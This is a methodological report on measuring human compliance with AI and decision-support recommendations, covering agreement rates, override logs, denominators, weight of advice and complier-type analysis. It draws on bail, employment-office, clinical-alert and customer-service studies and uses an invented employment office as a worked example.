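# Compliance with AI recommendations and its effect on measured results

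## From a recommendation to an outcome: the basic terms

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action while a person keeps the final decision. Judges, doctors, caseworkers and customer-service agents work with such systems. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a bail hearing may receive a set of risk scores and a recommendation that a fixed formula derives from them. The formula recommends either releasing the arrested person on a signature or demanding cash bail, and the judge is free to do either. This arrangement is common where the stakes are high. It makes the software's effect hard to measure because the advice changes nothing unless someone acts on it, and people often don't follow it.

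Before release, developers usually test a system on old records with known answers. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that the resulting scores measure how the algorithm performs alone. These scores don't show what would happen if someone received the algorithm as an aid.

A score on old records can also misrepresent the algorithm's own accuracy, because new cases may differ from old ones. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a blockage, in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on old records to 0.50 on live patients. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random infant with the condition above a random infant without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.) The team traced the drop to a new image format and a different mix of patient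 ages and affected sides. After fixes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to judge medical scenarios. Some had to consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models date from 2024 and far better ones have replaced them, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as current. A more lasting problem is that the models' scores on matching exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them.

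The recommended outcome is the result expected if people carried out every recommendation, and the realised outcome is the result of what they actually did. At best, tests on past data provide evidence only about the recommended outcome.

The organisation that deploys a tool has the most direct interest in the realised outcome. Alibaba tried an AI assistant with part of its customer-service staff for four weeks in early 2024 and, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), gave it to all agents the day after the trial ended. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that health organisations and regulators worldwide are also looking for guidance on how to gather this kind of evidence. Evaluators study what happens when people use AI, often through "uplift studies", which are randomised trials of how much access to AI increases what people can do. According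 to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), such trials inform deployment decisions, safety thresholds and public policy. Some of them concern harmful uses, where an effect that was small because participants barely used the tool would be falsely reassuring.

### The chain and where it breaks

There are five steps between the software and the result. The system produces a recommendation, the user sees it, the user reads it, the user acts on it, and the action affects an outcome. Any step can fail, and it is hard to tell from the final outcome figures which one did.

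A 2005 Swiss pilot, described in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009), is unusually well documented. It gave caseworkers in employment offices a statistical system that estimated, for each jobseeker and each type of programme, how many months of stable employment to expect over the following year. The system then suggested the best programme, or several when the estimates could not distinguish between them, but caseworkers kept full discretion.

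The recommendation itself can be faulty. The kidney model failed because its inputs had changed. With a chatbot, the user supplies the inputs and may leave out something relevant. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. Across all conversations, the models named a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, well below their rate when given the whole scenario.

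Next, someone has to look at the recommendation. The Swiss caseworkers had a one-hour introduction and a personal login, and the database recorded every access. They looked up the predictions at least once for 37% of the jobseekers in the treatment group. The predictions for the other 63% went unread, so they could not affect what the caseworkers did. Twenty-one caseworkers, 15% of those with access, never opened a prediction, and the Geneva offices ignored the project almost completely.

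People can see a recommendation without taking it in. The chatbots in the medical experiment mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users then wrote down as their answer, 38.7% were correct. So people who had the right answer on the screen were only slightly better than chance at picking it out from the wrong ones. The Swiss designers had tried to prevent this sort of confusion by marking the best programmes in green and the worst in red.

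A user can also understand the advice and decide against it. The reason may be good, such as the caseworker knowing something about the client that the database lacks, or bad, such as habit or resentment of the software. Behncke and colleagues found no sign that caseworkers with access to the tool chose the recommended programmes more often than those without it. They suspected that caseworkers were overconfident or feared the tool would later restrict their freedom to decide.

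The last link, from action to outcome, gets too little attention. In Dane County the judge's decision does not settle whether the person goes free. Some people pay the cash bail and leave, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, has asked for a hold. At Alibaba the assistant shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but the trial detected no fall in the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. The recommended action may also not work. Several evaluations of Swiss labour-market programmes had found moderate or even negative effects, which is why the government wanted better targeting. A caseworker who followed every recommendation would still help nobody if none of the available programmes worked.

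Wang and Baiocchi stress that the person who receives an AI recommendation is often not the person whose outcome is measured. In a drug trial the patient takes the pill and has the outcome, but when an algorithm alerts a doctor, the effect on the patient depends on what the doctor does. A null result may therefore mean that a useful algorithm delivered its advice in an unhelpful way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that, before collecting data, researchers write down the expected pathway, list the likely failures, including non-adoption, and decide how they would detect each one. Otherwise nobody can interpret a null result.

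### Two things that both go by the name of compliance

In many trials of AI tools, "compliance" means that people used the tool they were given. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Use was optional, and 84% of those with the assistant used it. The researchers estimated that 13% of the control group used their own AI tools, against instructions. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a six-month field experiment with Microsoft's office assistant, nearly 40% of the workers with access used it regularly. None of these figures shows whether people followed the AI's advice.

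In research on recommendations, "compliance" usually means following the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, use hiring as an example. A manager complies by hiring the applicant when the algorithm recommends hiring and rejecting the applicant when it recommends rejection. A manager who always does the opposite defies the recommendation.

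In this report, use means opening or running the tool, and compliance means taking the recommended decision. A radiologist may open the AI's report on every scan and overrule it every time, which is full use with no compliance.

With some tools, use is hard to distinguish from following. The Alibaba assistant drafted messages that an agent could send with one click, edit first, or ignore. The researchers counted a chat as "use" if the agent sent a draft, edited or not, which happened in 21.5% of chats. Among agents with access, 17.9% never used a draft and 6.2% used one in every chat. But this count measures following, because an agent who read the draft, learned from it what the customer's problem was and typed a fresh reply is counted as a non-user.

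### An invented employment office and four letters

Suppose an employment office must decide whether to send each of its 2,000 jobseekers to a training course. Software built on the office's past records recommends training or no training, and a caseworker makes the decision. The course has room for everyone, so sending one jobseeker never takes a place from another. A computer picks 1,000 of the cases at random, and in those the recommendation appears at the top of the file. In the other 1,000, the software stores its recommendation without showing it to the caseworker.

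Four letters describe each case. They follow Wang and Baiocchi; Ben-Michael and colleagues write A where R stands here.

| Letter | Meaning | In the employment office |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Recommendation shown or hidden | 1 if the file shows it, 0 if the software hides it |
| R | Recommendation | 1 for training, 0 for no training |
| D | Decision | 1 if the caseworker sends the jobseeker to training, 0 if not |
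| Y | Outcome | 1 if the jobseeker is in work a year later, 0 if not |

R is the content of the advice, which exists for all 2,000 jobseekers, while Z indicates only whether the file displays that advice to the caseworker. Z = 1 doesn't guarantee that the caseworker read it, since a busy person can scroll past the top of a file.

Each case has two potential decisions. D(1) is the decision the caseworker would make after seeing the recommendation, and D(0) is the decision the same caseworker would make without it. If the caseworker would send a jobseeker to training only after seeing the software recommend it, then D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0. The influence of the recommendation on that case is D(1) − D(0), which nobody can observe because the caseworker decides the case either with the recommendation or without it.

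The outcome also has potential versions. Y(1) is what happens to the jobseeker after training, and Y(0) is what happens without it. Writing Y as depending on D but not Z assumes that showing the recommendation affects the jobseeker only through the decision. In Dane County, this required that the arrested person not know whether the judge had seen the scores. A judge who mentioned the scores in court might change the person's behaviour directly, which would violate the assumption.

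Although half of each pair is missing, random assignment lets us estimate the average difference between the two halves. The 1,000 cases with Z = 1 are the treatment group and the 1,000 with Z = 0 are the control group. Because chance alone decided the assignment, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things the office never recorded, such as how badly each jobseeker wants a job. The control group's decisions can therefore stand in for what caseworkers would have done in the treatment group without the software. A difference in average Y too large to be due to chance must come from showing the recommendation. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which counts every case in its assigned group, whether or not the caseworker followed the recommendation. If caseworkers had chosen when to consult the software, they might have used it only for the hardest clients,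 and that alone would have made the software look harmful.

The invented office randomises by case, as Dane County did, whereas Alibaba randomised by agent and the Swiss pilot by caseworker. Behncke and colleagues rejected randomising by case because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients would try to extrapolate them to the rest, and the control group would no longer show what happens without the software. This example assumes for convenience that caseworkers judge each file afresh, though that is unrealistic.

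In the control group, the software runs in silent mode, which means that it processes real cases and records its recommendations without showing them to the user. Hospitals use silent mode mostly to test software before launch, and call it names such as "silent trial" or "shadow mode". *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a typical case, in which an AI system read chest X-rays while its output was hidden from radiologists and clinicians. Bad recommendations can't harm patients in such a test, but because no user sees them, the test covers only the first step from recommendation to outcome, the quality of the recommendation. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. The great majority reported technical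 scores like AUC, and far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found at the time.

In a randomised trial, silent mode also provides the recommendations (R) for the control group, as it did in the Swiss pilot in 2005. Without those stored recommendations, the employment office could count how often caseworkers in the treatment group did what the software recommended, but it could not estimate how often they would have done the same thing without seeing the recommendations.

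## What counts as following a recommendation

Evaluators who measure how often people follow recommendations must decide what counts as following in their records and which cases go in the denominator. The common statistics differ on both points. In the table, R is the recommendation and D the decision, as before. In the last two rows, both are quantities, such as doses, and F is the user's first judgement, made before seeing the advice.

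| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | cases where D = R ÷ all cases |
| Acceptance rate | alerts the user accepted ÷ alerts shown |
| Override rate | alerts the user overrode ÷ alerts shown |
| Graded compliance | share of cases rated full, partial or none; or steps carried out ÷ steps recommended |
| Distance | average size of D − R, ignoring the sign |
| Weight of advice | (D − F) ÷ (R − F) |

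The agreement rate needs only the recommendation and the final decision, so evaluators can also compute it for a control group in silent mode. Its main fault is that it counts coincidental agreement, where the user would have made the same decision anyway. The other statistics also have faults, and most of the evidence about them comes from hospital alerts.

### Clicks and orders

Acceptance and override rates usually come from alert logs. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found each rate in ten of them. Both rates are shares of all alerts that fired. An override could include ignoring the alert or closing it without taking the recommended action. In this report, an override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation, and a click on "override" is only rough evidence of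 one.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared clicks with orders in a randomised trial at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It offered ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test, and the doctor had to accept, defer or override it before continuing. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%, so subtracting the override rate from 100% would overstate acceptance. Accepting only put the order in a basket, where the doctor still had to sign it. Doctors placed the blood test order in 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of those orders, so they signed one in about 9% of alerts.

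Many doctors wrote the order in the usual way, outside the alert. The 9% figure leaves these orders out, which makes the alert look like a failure. In the treatment group, 49.9% of patients received an action in line with the recommendation, against 34.6% in the control group, where the alerts fired silently. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 9%, which counts blood tests per alert rather than patients who received any recommended action. Still, the alert's own log left out most of what doctors did.

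Some of the overrides were really agreement. Doctors could type a comment when they overrode the alert, and a few typed "already discussed" or "done". There were mistakes in the other direction too. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by accident, and the patient pointed out the error.

The wording of the override menu can distort the rate even more. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 warnings about dangerous drug combinations at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The two most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). If those doctors did monitor the patient or adjust the dose, they followed the advice while keeping the prescription, and the share of warnings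 they went against falls from 92% to about 37%, but the override log can't show whether they did.

Override rates are still the most widely available figures, and they are high. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Part of this variation comes from differences in the alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that had removed unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, about twice the pooled acceptance rate.

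A high override rate could mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software sends too many pointless ones. To tell which, someone has to judge whether each override was appropriate, and few researchers do this. Only 3 of the 22 reviews Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, estimates of inappropriate overriding ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to be of much use.

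A high compliance rate has the same weakness. In an experiment described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated adviser in 74.6% of trials where its advice was sound and in 68% of trials where it was wrong. A single rate of around 70% might suggest that people were using the advice sensibly, although they could barely tell good advice from bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes experiments that avoid this problem by separately reporting how often people accept correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. This method requires someone to know the right answer, and in most field studies nobody does at the time.

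### The choice of denominator

Suppose the invented employment office changes its software to send a message to the caseworker's inbox when it recommends training and to send nothing when it recommends no training. The message looks like any other until the caseworker opens it. The caseworker notes a provisional decision on each file before looking at the inbox.

The office then examines 100 files. The software recommended training in 20 of them, and caseworkers opened the message in 10 of those 20. In 7 of the 10, the caseworker had already planned on training and kept that plan. In the other 3, the caseworker had planned against training but switched to it after reading the message. Of the 10 jobseekers whose messages the caseworkers did not open, 2 were also sent to training. The software recommended no training for the remaining 80 jobseekers, and caseworkers kept 76 of them out of it.

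| Denominator | Recommendation followed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| Cases with a message | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Messages opened | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Messages opened where the caseworker had first disagreed | 1 of 3 | 33% |

All four rates are correct. A company selling the software would probably quote the 86%, but most of that comes from jobseekers who were unlikely to be sent to training anyway. The 50% is the most useful figure for a manager who wants to know how often a training recommendation leads to training. The 80% leaves out everyone who ignored the message, and it may also make the software look better than it is because caseworkers choose which messages to open. Only one of the hundred decisions changed after a caseworker read a message. The last row comes closest to measuring influence, but it is based on three cases and requires a provisional decision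 that most offices never record.

Knighton, Kuttler and colleagues (2022), in *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation*, used a denominator similar to the previous one. Their tool alerted intensive care clinicians in 13 hospitals to patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and whose ventilator settings did not follow the guidelines. It sent no alert if the treatment was already right, so the count excluded cases where clinicians had nothing to change. The researchers counted a recommendation as followed if the treatment changed accordingly, usually within two hours. By this definition, clinicians followed 1,566 of 3,281 recommendations, or 48%.

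Clinicians followed 65% of recommendations to adjust settings for patients already on the hospitals' computerised ventilation protocol, and 14% of recommendations to adopt the protocol. Starting a protocol is a bigger step than changing a setting, so a gap is unsurprising. But the 65% is an average of very different rates. One type of recommendation, about the combination of oxygen level and air pressure, made up 58.5% of everything the tool sent, and clinicians followed it 71.5% of the time. The rate for all the other types together works out at 14%, and hardly any type had a rate near the overall 48%.

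The study had no group without alerts, so some of the changes might have happened within two hours anyway. It also counted recommendations rather than patients, so the patients who set off the most messages have the most weight. The tool sent an average of 6.3 messages each time it detected a patient with possible lung failure and the wrong treatment.

Compliance rates can depend as much on the mix of patients as on the mix of messages. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts overall: 40% for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 96% for everyone else. Even with the same software and equally attentive doctors, a clinic with more previous users could therefore report much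 lower compliance.

All this makes it risky to compare compliance rates across studies, and many studies don't report one. Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, reviewed 20 randomised trials of decision support, including the one by Samal's team. Clinicians' compliance ranged from 17% to 74% in the trials that gave figures. Two trials described compliance only in words, and four didn't report it.

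Even that range is doubtful. Both of its ends also appear in the review as dosing results from two of the trials it cites for compliance. In one trial, the rate of suitable dosing was 17% with the software, and in the other, the rate of excessive dosing was 74% without it. If the range came from those results, its upper end is the rate of excessive dosing among doctors who didn't have the software. The reviewers could pool outcomes from only 6 of the 20 trials, because none of the other 14 shared a definition, a denominator and a measure of effect with another trial.

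A broader meta-analysis by Kouri and colleagues (2022), quoted in Healthcare Economist, found that the average uptake of clinical decision support was 34.2% (confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, so we don't know whether the rest had similar rates.

### Following part of a recommendation

Many recommendations have several parts, and people follow some parts but not others. Evaluators can then grade compliance instead of scoring it yes or no, as in a randomised trial in Kenya, or measure how much the recommended and actual choices overlap, as researchers did in Sierra Leone.

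*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example from a university's security operations centre, where analysts check alerts about possible intrusions into the computer network. Analysts close each alert's ticket by filing a report. The researchers built an AI agent that gathered the evidence on an alert and drafted this report, with a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) and a recommended action. They compared the draft with the filed report for 108 tickets.

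Analysts used at least some of the AI's text in 91% of the closing reports, reached the same verdict as the AI in 67%, and kept its recommended action in 69%. The 91% measures how useful analysts found the AI's evidence and wording, but an analyst could copy all of the evidence and still reject the conclusion. The 67% measures agreement on the diagnosis. The 69% is closest to what this report means by compliance, because it concerns the action to take.

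The 69% figure also overstates compliance because it includes all 38 tickets in which the draft called the alert benign. Those drafts recommended doing nothing, so the analyst had no action to delete. In the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommended action in 36 (51%) and deleted it in 34. In two of those 34, someone had already taken the action, so the deletion again reflected agreement.

Of the same tickets, analysts used the draft word for word in 35, partly in 63 and not at all in 10. In 20 of the 63, they pasted in almost the entire draft and removed only the recommended action. Those 20 are close to full compliance in their text but override the recommended action, and they get the same "partial" grade as tickets where the analyst merely trimmed the wording.

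The researchers also scored the similarity of the two texts from 0% to 100%, a finer scale than the three grades. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because any two reports on the same incident mention the same addresses and devices. The median of 96.7% should therefore be compared with about 50%, the score for no reuse, rather than with 0%.

Analysts chose which tickets to run through the AI, and they may have picked the ones they expected it to handle well. Even in the last four weeks, they used it for only 47.9% of the centre's tickets, so none of the three rates describes the centre's work as a whole.

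Where a tool comes with a set procedure, evaluators can score people against a checklist. *Peering into the black box* (Wyatt, Branda and colleagues, 2014) scored recordings of 229 consultations in which clinicians were supposed to use a decision aid to go through treatment options with a patient. On average, clinicians carried out 58% of the steps. This score measures how much of the aid's procedure clinicians followed, since the aid left the choice of treatment to the clinician and the patient. The researchers also set a threshold for acceptable use at two-thirds of the steps, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", and 47% of the consultations passed it. Patients tended to know more about their options when the clinician had carried out more of the steps, but whether the consultation passed the threshold made no difference, so recording only pass or fail would have missed the connection.

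### Doses and other quantities

When the recommendation is a number, exact agreement is too strict a test. Suppose the employment office's software recommends a 20-week course. One caseworker first has 10 weeks in mind and settles on 14 after seeing the recommendation. The distance from the advice is 6 weeks, and the weight of advice is (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4, meaning the caseworker moved 40% of the way to the recommendation. A colleague has 18 weeks in mind and sticks to it after seeing the same recommendation. The colleague's distance is only 2 weeks, but the weight of advice is zero. Judged by distance, the colleague is more compliant, although the software had no effect on the colleague's decision.

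Weight of advice is the better measure of influence, but it can give meaningless values when the first judgement is close to the advice. A caseworker who goes from 19 weeks to 22 after being advised 20 gets a weight of 3, which can't be read as a share of the distance to the advice. If the first judgement equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case has to be left out. The average can also mislead, because 0.5 might mean that everybody went halfway or that half the users adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula gives 1 if the user switches and 0 if not, and it is defined only where the user's first judgement differed from the advice. In the inbox example, the average among opened messages is 1 in 3, as shown in the last row of the table.

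The measure also requires people to record their first judgement. Experimenters can ask for this, but in a workplace it takes extra time, and writing a number down may make people more reluctant to change it.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured the AI's influence without asking doctors for a judgement before they saw its advice. They showed 86 intensive care doctors simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked for doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For the same patient, some doctors saw the doses an AI suggested and others saw no suggestion. The two groups' fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres per hour. This is good evidence that the AI influenced the doctors, but the researchers ignored the sign of the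 difference, so a move away from the AI's dose counts as much as a move towards it.

One study measured adherence as the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's. The doctors also reported how useful they had found the AI's explanations, and their answers did not correlate with this distance. Questionnaires about a tool may therefore be a poor substitute for records of what people do with it.

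### Alarms and silence

Much decision-support software gives advice only when something seems wrong. If it sends nothing, the user can take that as advice to carry on. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use separate names for the responses to an alarm and to silence. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), compliance is the response to an alarm, whether the alarm is true or false, and reliance is the response when the system is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes reliance as a tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. Both words refer only to behaviour, so someone who responds to every alarm for fear of a reprimand is fully compliant, even if they don't trust the system at all.

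In this report, compliance also covers following a recommendation to do nothing. The narrower meanings are useful for separating an agreement rate into its parts. In the inbox example, compliance with the messages is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and reliance on silence is 76 out of 80, or 95%. The agreement rate is their weighted average, 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95% = 86%. If the software sent half as many messages and both rates stayed the same, agreement would rise to about 91%, even though caseworkers would be no more likely to follow a message.

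Compliance and reliance are somewhat independent, according to the 2019 paper, and different factors affect them. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance, by making people ignore alarms, and missed problems to reduce reliance, by making people keep checking when the system is silent. The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment with false alarms in which participants watching road scenes ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings. Some of the earlier simulator studies it cites found lower compliance with systems prone to false alarms, while others found about the same. In one of those studies false alarms helped, because drivers who had stopped listening to the system also relied on it less and so were less affected when it missed a hazard.

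An alert log can't measure reliance, because it contains only the alerts. In a check on 73 patients, the lung-ventilation tool missed about one in seven of those who had lung failure. A clinician who assumed that no alert meant no lung failure could have missed them too, and the 3,281 recommendations would not have shown it. The absence of an alert could also mean that the tool had detected lung failure but the treatment was already right.

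To measure reliance, evaluators need records of the cases where the software sent no message, and some idea of what people would have done in them without the software. The caseworkers who kept 76 jobseekers out of training may have paid no attention to the lack of a message, or they may have looked at those files less carefully because they expected a message about anyone they had overlooked. In the second case, even their provisional decisions depended on the software.

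## Agreement with the AI versus influence by the AI

Suppose that caseworkers in the invented employment office make the recommended decision in 70% of the 1,000 cases where they see the recommendation. In the 1,000 cases where the software runs in silent mode, they make the recommended decision 60% of the time without seeing it. Showing the recommendation therefore raises agreement by only 10 percentage points, and about 600 of the 700 agreements would have happened without it. A manager who saw only the 70% figure might wrongly conclude that caseworkers follow the software most of the time.

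The 10-point gap, the first stage, measures the software's influence on decisions. The 70% agreement rate mostly reflects how often caseworkers and the software reach the same answer independently.

Agreement can be high even if the AI's recommendations and people's decisions are unrelated. If the software recommends training for 20% of jobseekers and caseworkers pick 20% at random, the recommendation and the decision will both be for training in 4% of cases and both be against it in 64%, an agreement rate of 68%. If both figures are 2%, agreement is 96%, so software that looks for rare problems can have a very high agreement rate without influencing any decisions.

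In the Swiss pilot, caseworkers could agree with the software without being influenced by it. Behncke and colleagues counted a match if a caseworker assigned the top-rated programme within 90 days or, more generously, any programme in the group marked as best. "No programme" was one of the options, so a caseworker could match the software by doing nothing. Caseworkers with access to the predictions and those without had the same match rate, 12% on the strict definition and 29% on the generous one.

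The regional figures are even more misleading without the control group. On the generous definition, caseworkers with access matched the software for 44% of jobseekers in Basel and 19% in Zürich. The rates without access were almost the same, at 45% and 18%, so the difference between the regions doesn't show that Basel's caseworkers were more willing to take advice. In Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened a prediction, 14% of their choices still matched one.

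A first stage of zero may mean only that users already do what the software recommends. Behncke and colleagues could rule this out because the match rate without access was so low. In the invented office, caseworkers who can't see the recommendation depart from it in 40% of cases. Showing it to them lowers that to 30%, which removes a quarter of the disagreement. An office where agreement rises from 90% to 96% has a smaller first stage, at 6 points, but its software removes 60% of the disagreement. Evaluators should report agreement rates both with and without access so that readers can calculate the first stage and the share of disagreement removed.

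Influence is also harder to measure precisely than agreement. With 1,000 independent cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 73% for the 70% figure and about 6 to 14 points for the 10-point gap. A much smaller trial could easily fail to detect the gap.

The Swiss caseworkers left most predictions unopened, and there is no clear evidence that they followed the ones they opened. Because caseworkers chose which to open, Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate how opening a prediction affected the match rate. For jobseekers already registered when the pilot began, the estimate was zero. Only one of their 40 estimates, across regions and definitions, was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce. In that estimate, opening a prediction lowered the match rate for new jobseekers in Basel by 15 points.

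### Four types of case

Interpreting the first stage as a share of cases requires an assumption about how caseworkers respond to the recommendation. Each case is one of four types, depending on what the caseworker would decide with and without it.

| Type of case | Decision if hidden | Decision if shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees anyway | As recommended | As recommended |
| Complier | Not as recommended | As recommended |
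| Never follows | Not as recommended | Not as recommended |
| Moves away | As recommended | Not as recommended |

Wang and Baiocchi call these always aligned, yielding, never aligned and contrarian. They avoid the older names from drug trials (always-taker, complier, never-taker and defier) because those usually describe whether someone takes a treatment, not whether a decision matches a recommendation. For example, a caseworker may be determined to send a certain jobseeker to training regardless of the recommendation. That case is "agrees anyway" if the software recommends training and "never follows" if it recommends no training.

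The types describe cases, so one caseworker can handle cases of all four types in a morning. Statisticians call these groups principal strata. As *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) explains, everyone in a stratum has the same pair of potential responses, one for each assignment. A case's type therefore doesn't depend on whether the computer showed or hid the recommendation, so the shown and hidden cases have the same mix of types on average.

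This makes it possible to count. In the group that saw the recommendation, the agreements are the cases that agree anyway plus the compliers, and together they make up 70%. In the silent group, the agreements are the cases that agree anyway plus the cases that move away, and together they make up 60%. Subtracting one from the other leaves compliers minus cases that move away, which equals 10%. Many combinations fit:

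| Moves away | Complier | Agrees anyway | Never follows | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The bottom row is the extreme case because caseworkers who saw the recommendation departed from it only 30% of the time. The two agreement rates are therefore compatible with the software having changed as few as 10% of decisions or as many as 70%, many of them in the wrong direction.

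Monotonicity, the assumption that showing a recommendation never pushes a user away from it, leaves only the top row. This assumption is usually reasonable, although a caseworker who resents the software might violate it. If it holds, the office can conclude that the recommendation changed about 10% of decisions, and that caseworkers would have departed from it in another 30% whether or not they saw it.

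Nobody can identify the individual compliers, though. Among the 700 cases where caseworkers saw the recommendation and agreed, about 100 are compliers and 600 would have agreed anyway, and their files look the same. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) describes this mixing in trials generally. In the silent group, about 100 more compliers are mixed in among the 400 disagreements. Monotonicity does let us classify some other cases. If a caseworker saw the recommendation and disagreed, they would also have disagreed without seeing it, and if a caseworker agreed without seeing it, they would also have agreed after seeing it.

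Wang and Baiocchi set out a method for describing the compliers as a group from those known cases. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 jobseekers are over 50. They account for 90 of the 300 cases where the recommendation is never followed, and 150 of the 600 where the decision would agree with it anyway. That leaves 60 of the 100 compliers, so 60% of the compliers are over 50, twice the share among all jobseekers. The office would have learned that its software mostly changes decisions about older people. This estimate is sensitive to small errors because it comes from subtracting two much larger groups. If 160 of the cases that would agree anyway involved someone over 50, rather than 150, the figure would drop from 60% to 50%.

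### Compliance and the decision without advice

McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, describe the same responses in a way that also covers software that sometimes makes no recommendation. In their model the software can recommend yes, recommend no or stay silent, so each case has three potential decisions. Since each decision is yes or no, there are eight combinations, which they sort into four responses:

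- **Ignore:** the user makes the same decision whatever the software recommends.
- **Comply:** the user takes the recommended decision, whichever it is.
- **Defy:** the user always does the opposite of the recommendation.
- **Change:** the user makes one decision when the software is silent and the opposite one when it recommends anything at all.

They then assume that a yes recommendation can change a user's decision from no to yes but never from yes to no, and that a no recommendation can only do the reverse. This assumption, their version of monotonicity, rules out defying and changing. They argue that such behaviour rarely makes sense unless the software is badly designed or the user has reason to work against it.

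Two facts then describe any case. One is A, the "active decision" that the user makes when the software is silent. The other is C, which is 1 if the user would comply and 0 if the user would ignore the software. The final decision is the recommendation R if there is one and C = 1, and it is A otherwise. Combining the two facts gives three of the four types of case:

| | A is the same as R | A differs from R |
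|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | Agrees anyway | Complier |
| C = 0 | Agrees anyway | Never follows |

In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the user complies throughout the top row, but the recommendation changes the decision only in the top right cell. An agreement rate counts three of the four cells, including two in which the AI has no influence.

The two cells marked "agrees anyway" look identical until the software recommends something else. Suppose a faulty update makes the software recommend no training for jobseekers who need it. Where C = 1, caseworkers who had been right on their own would now follow the bad advice, and where C = 0 they would decide as before. Neither agreement with good recommendations nor the first stage can show whether a caseworker is careful or approves whatever appears.

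McLaughlin and Spiess point out that users may treat a missing recommendation as information, which would distort an estimate of A from a group shown no recommendations. In the invented office, the computer hides recommendations at random, so a blank file is unrelated to the jobseeker, but a caseworker who didn't know this might read something into it. Responses can also depend on the software's overall pattern of advice, since a recommendation to hire means little if the software recommends hiring everybody. A first stage therefore applies only to one version of the software, presented in one way.

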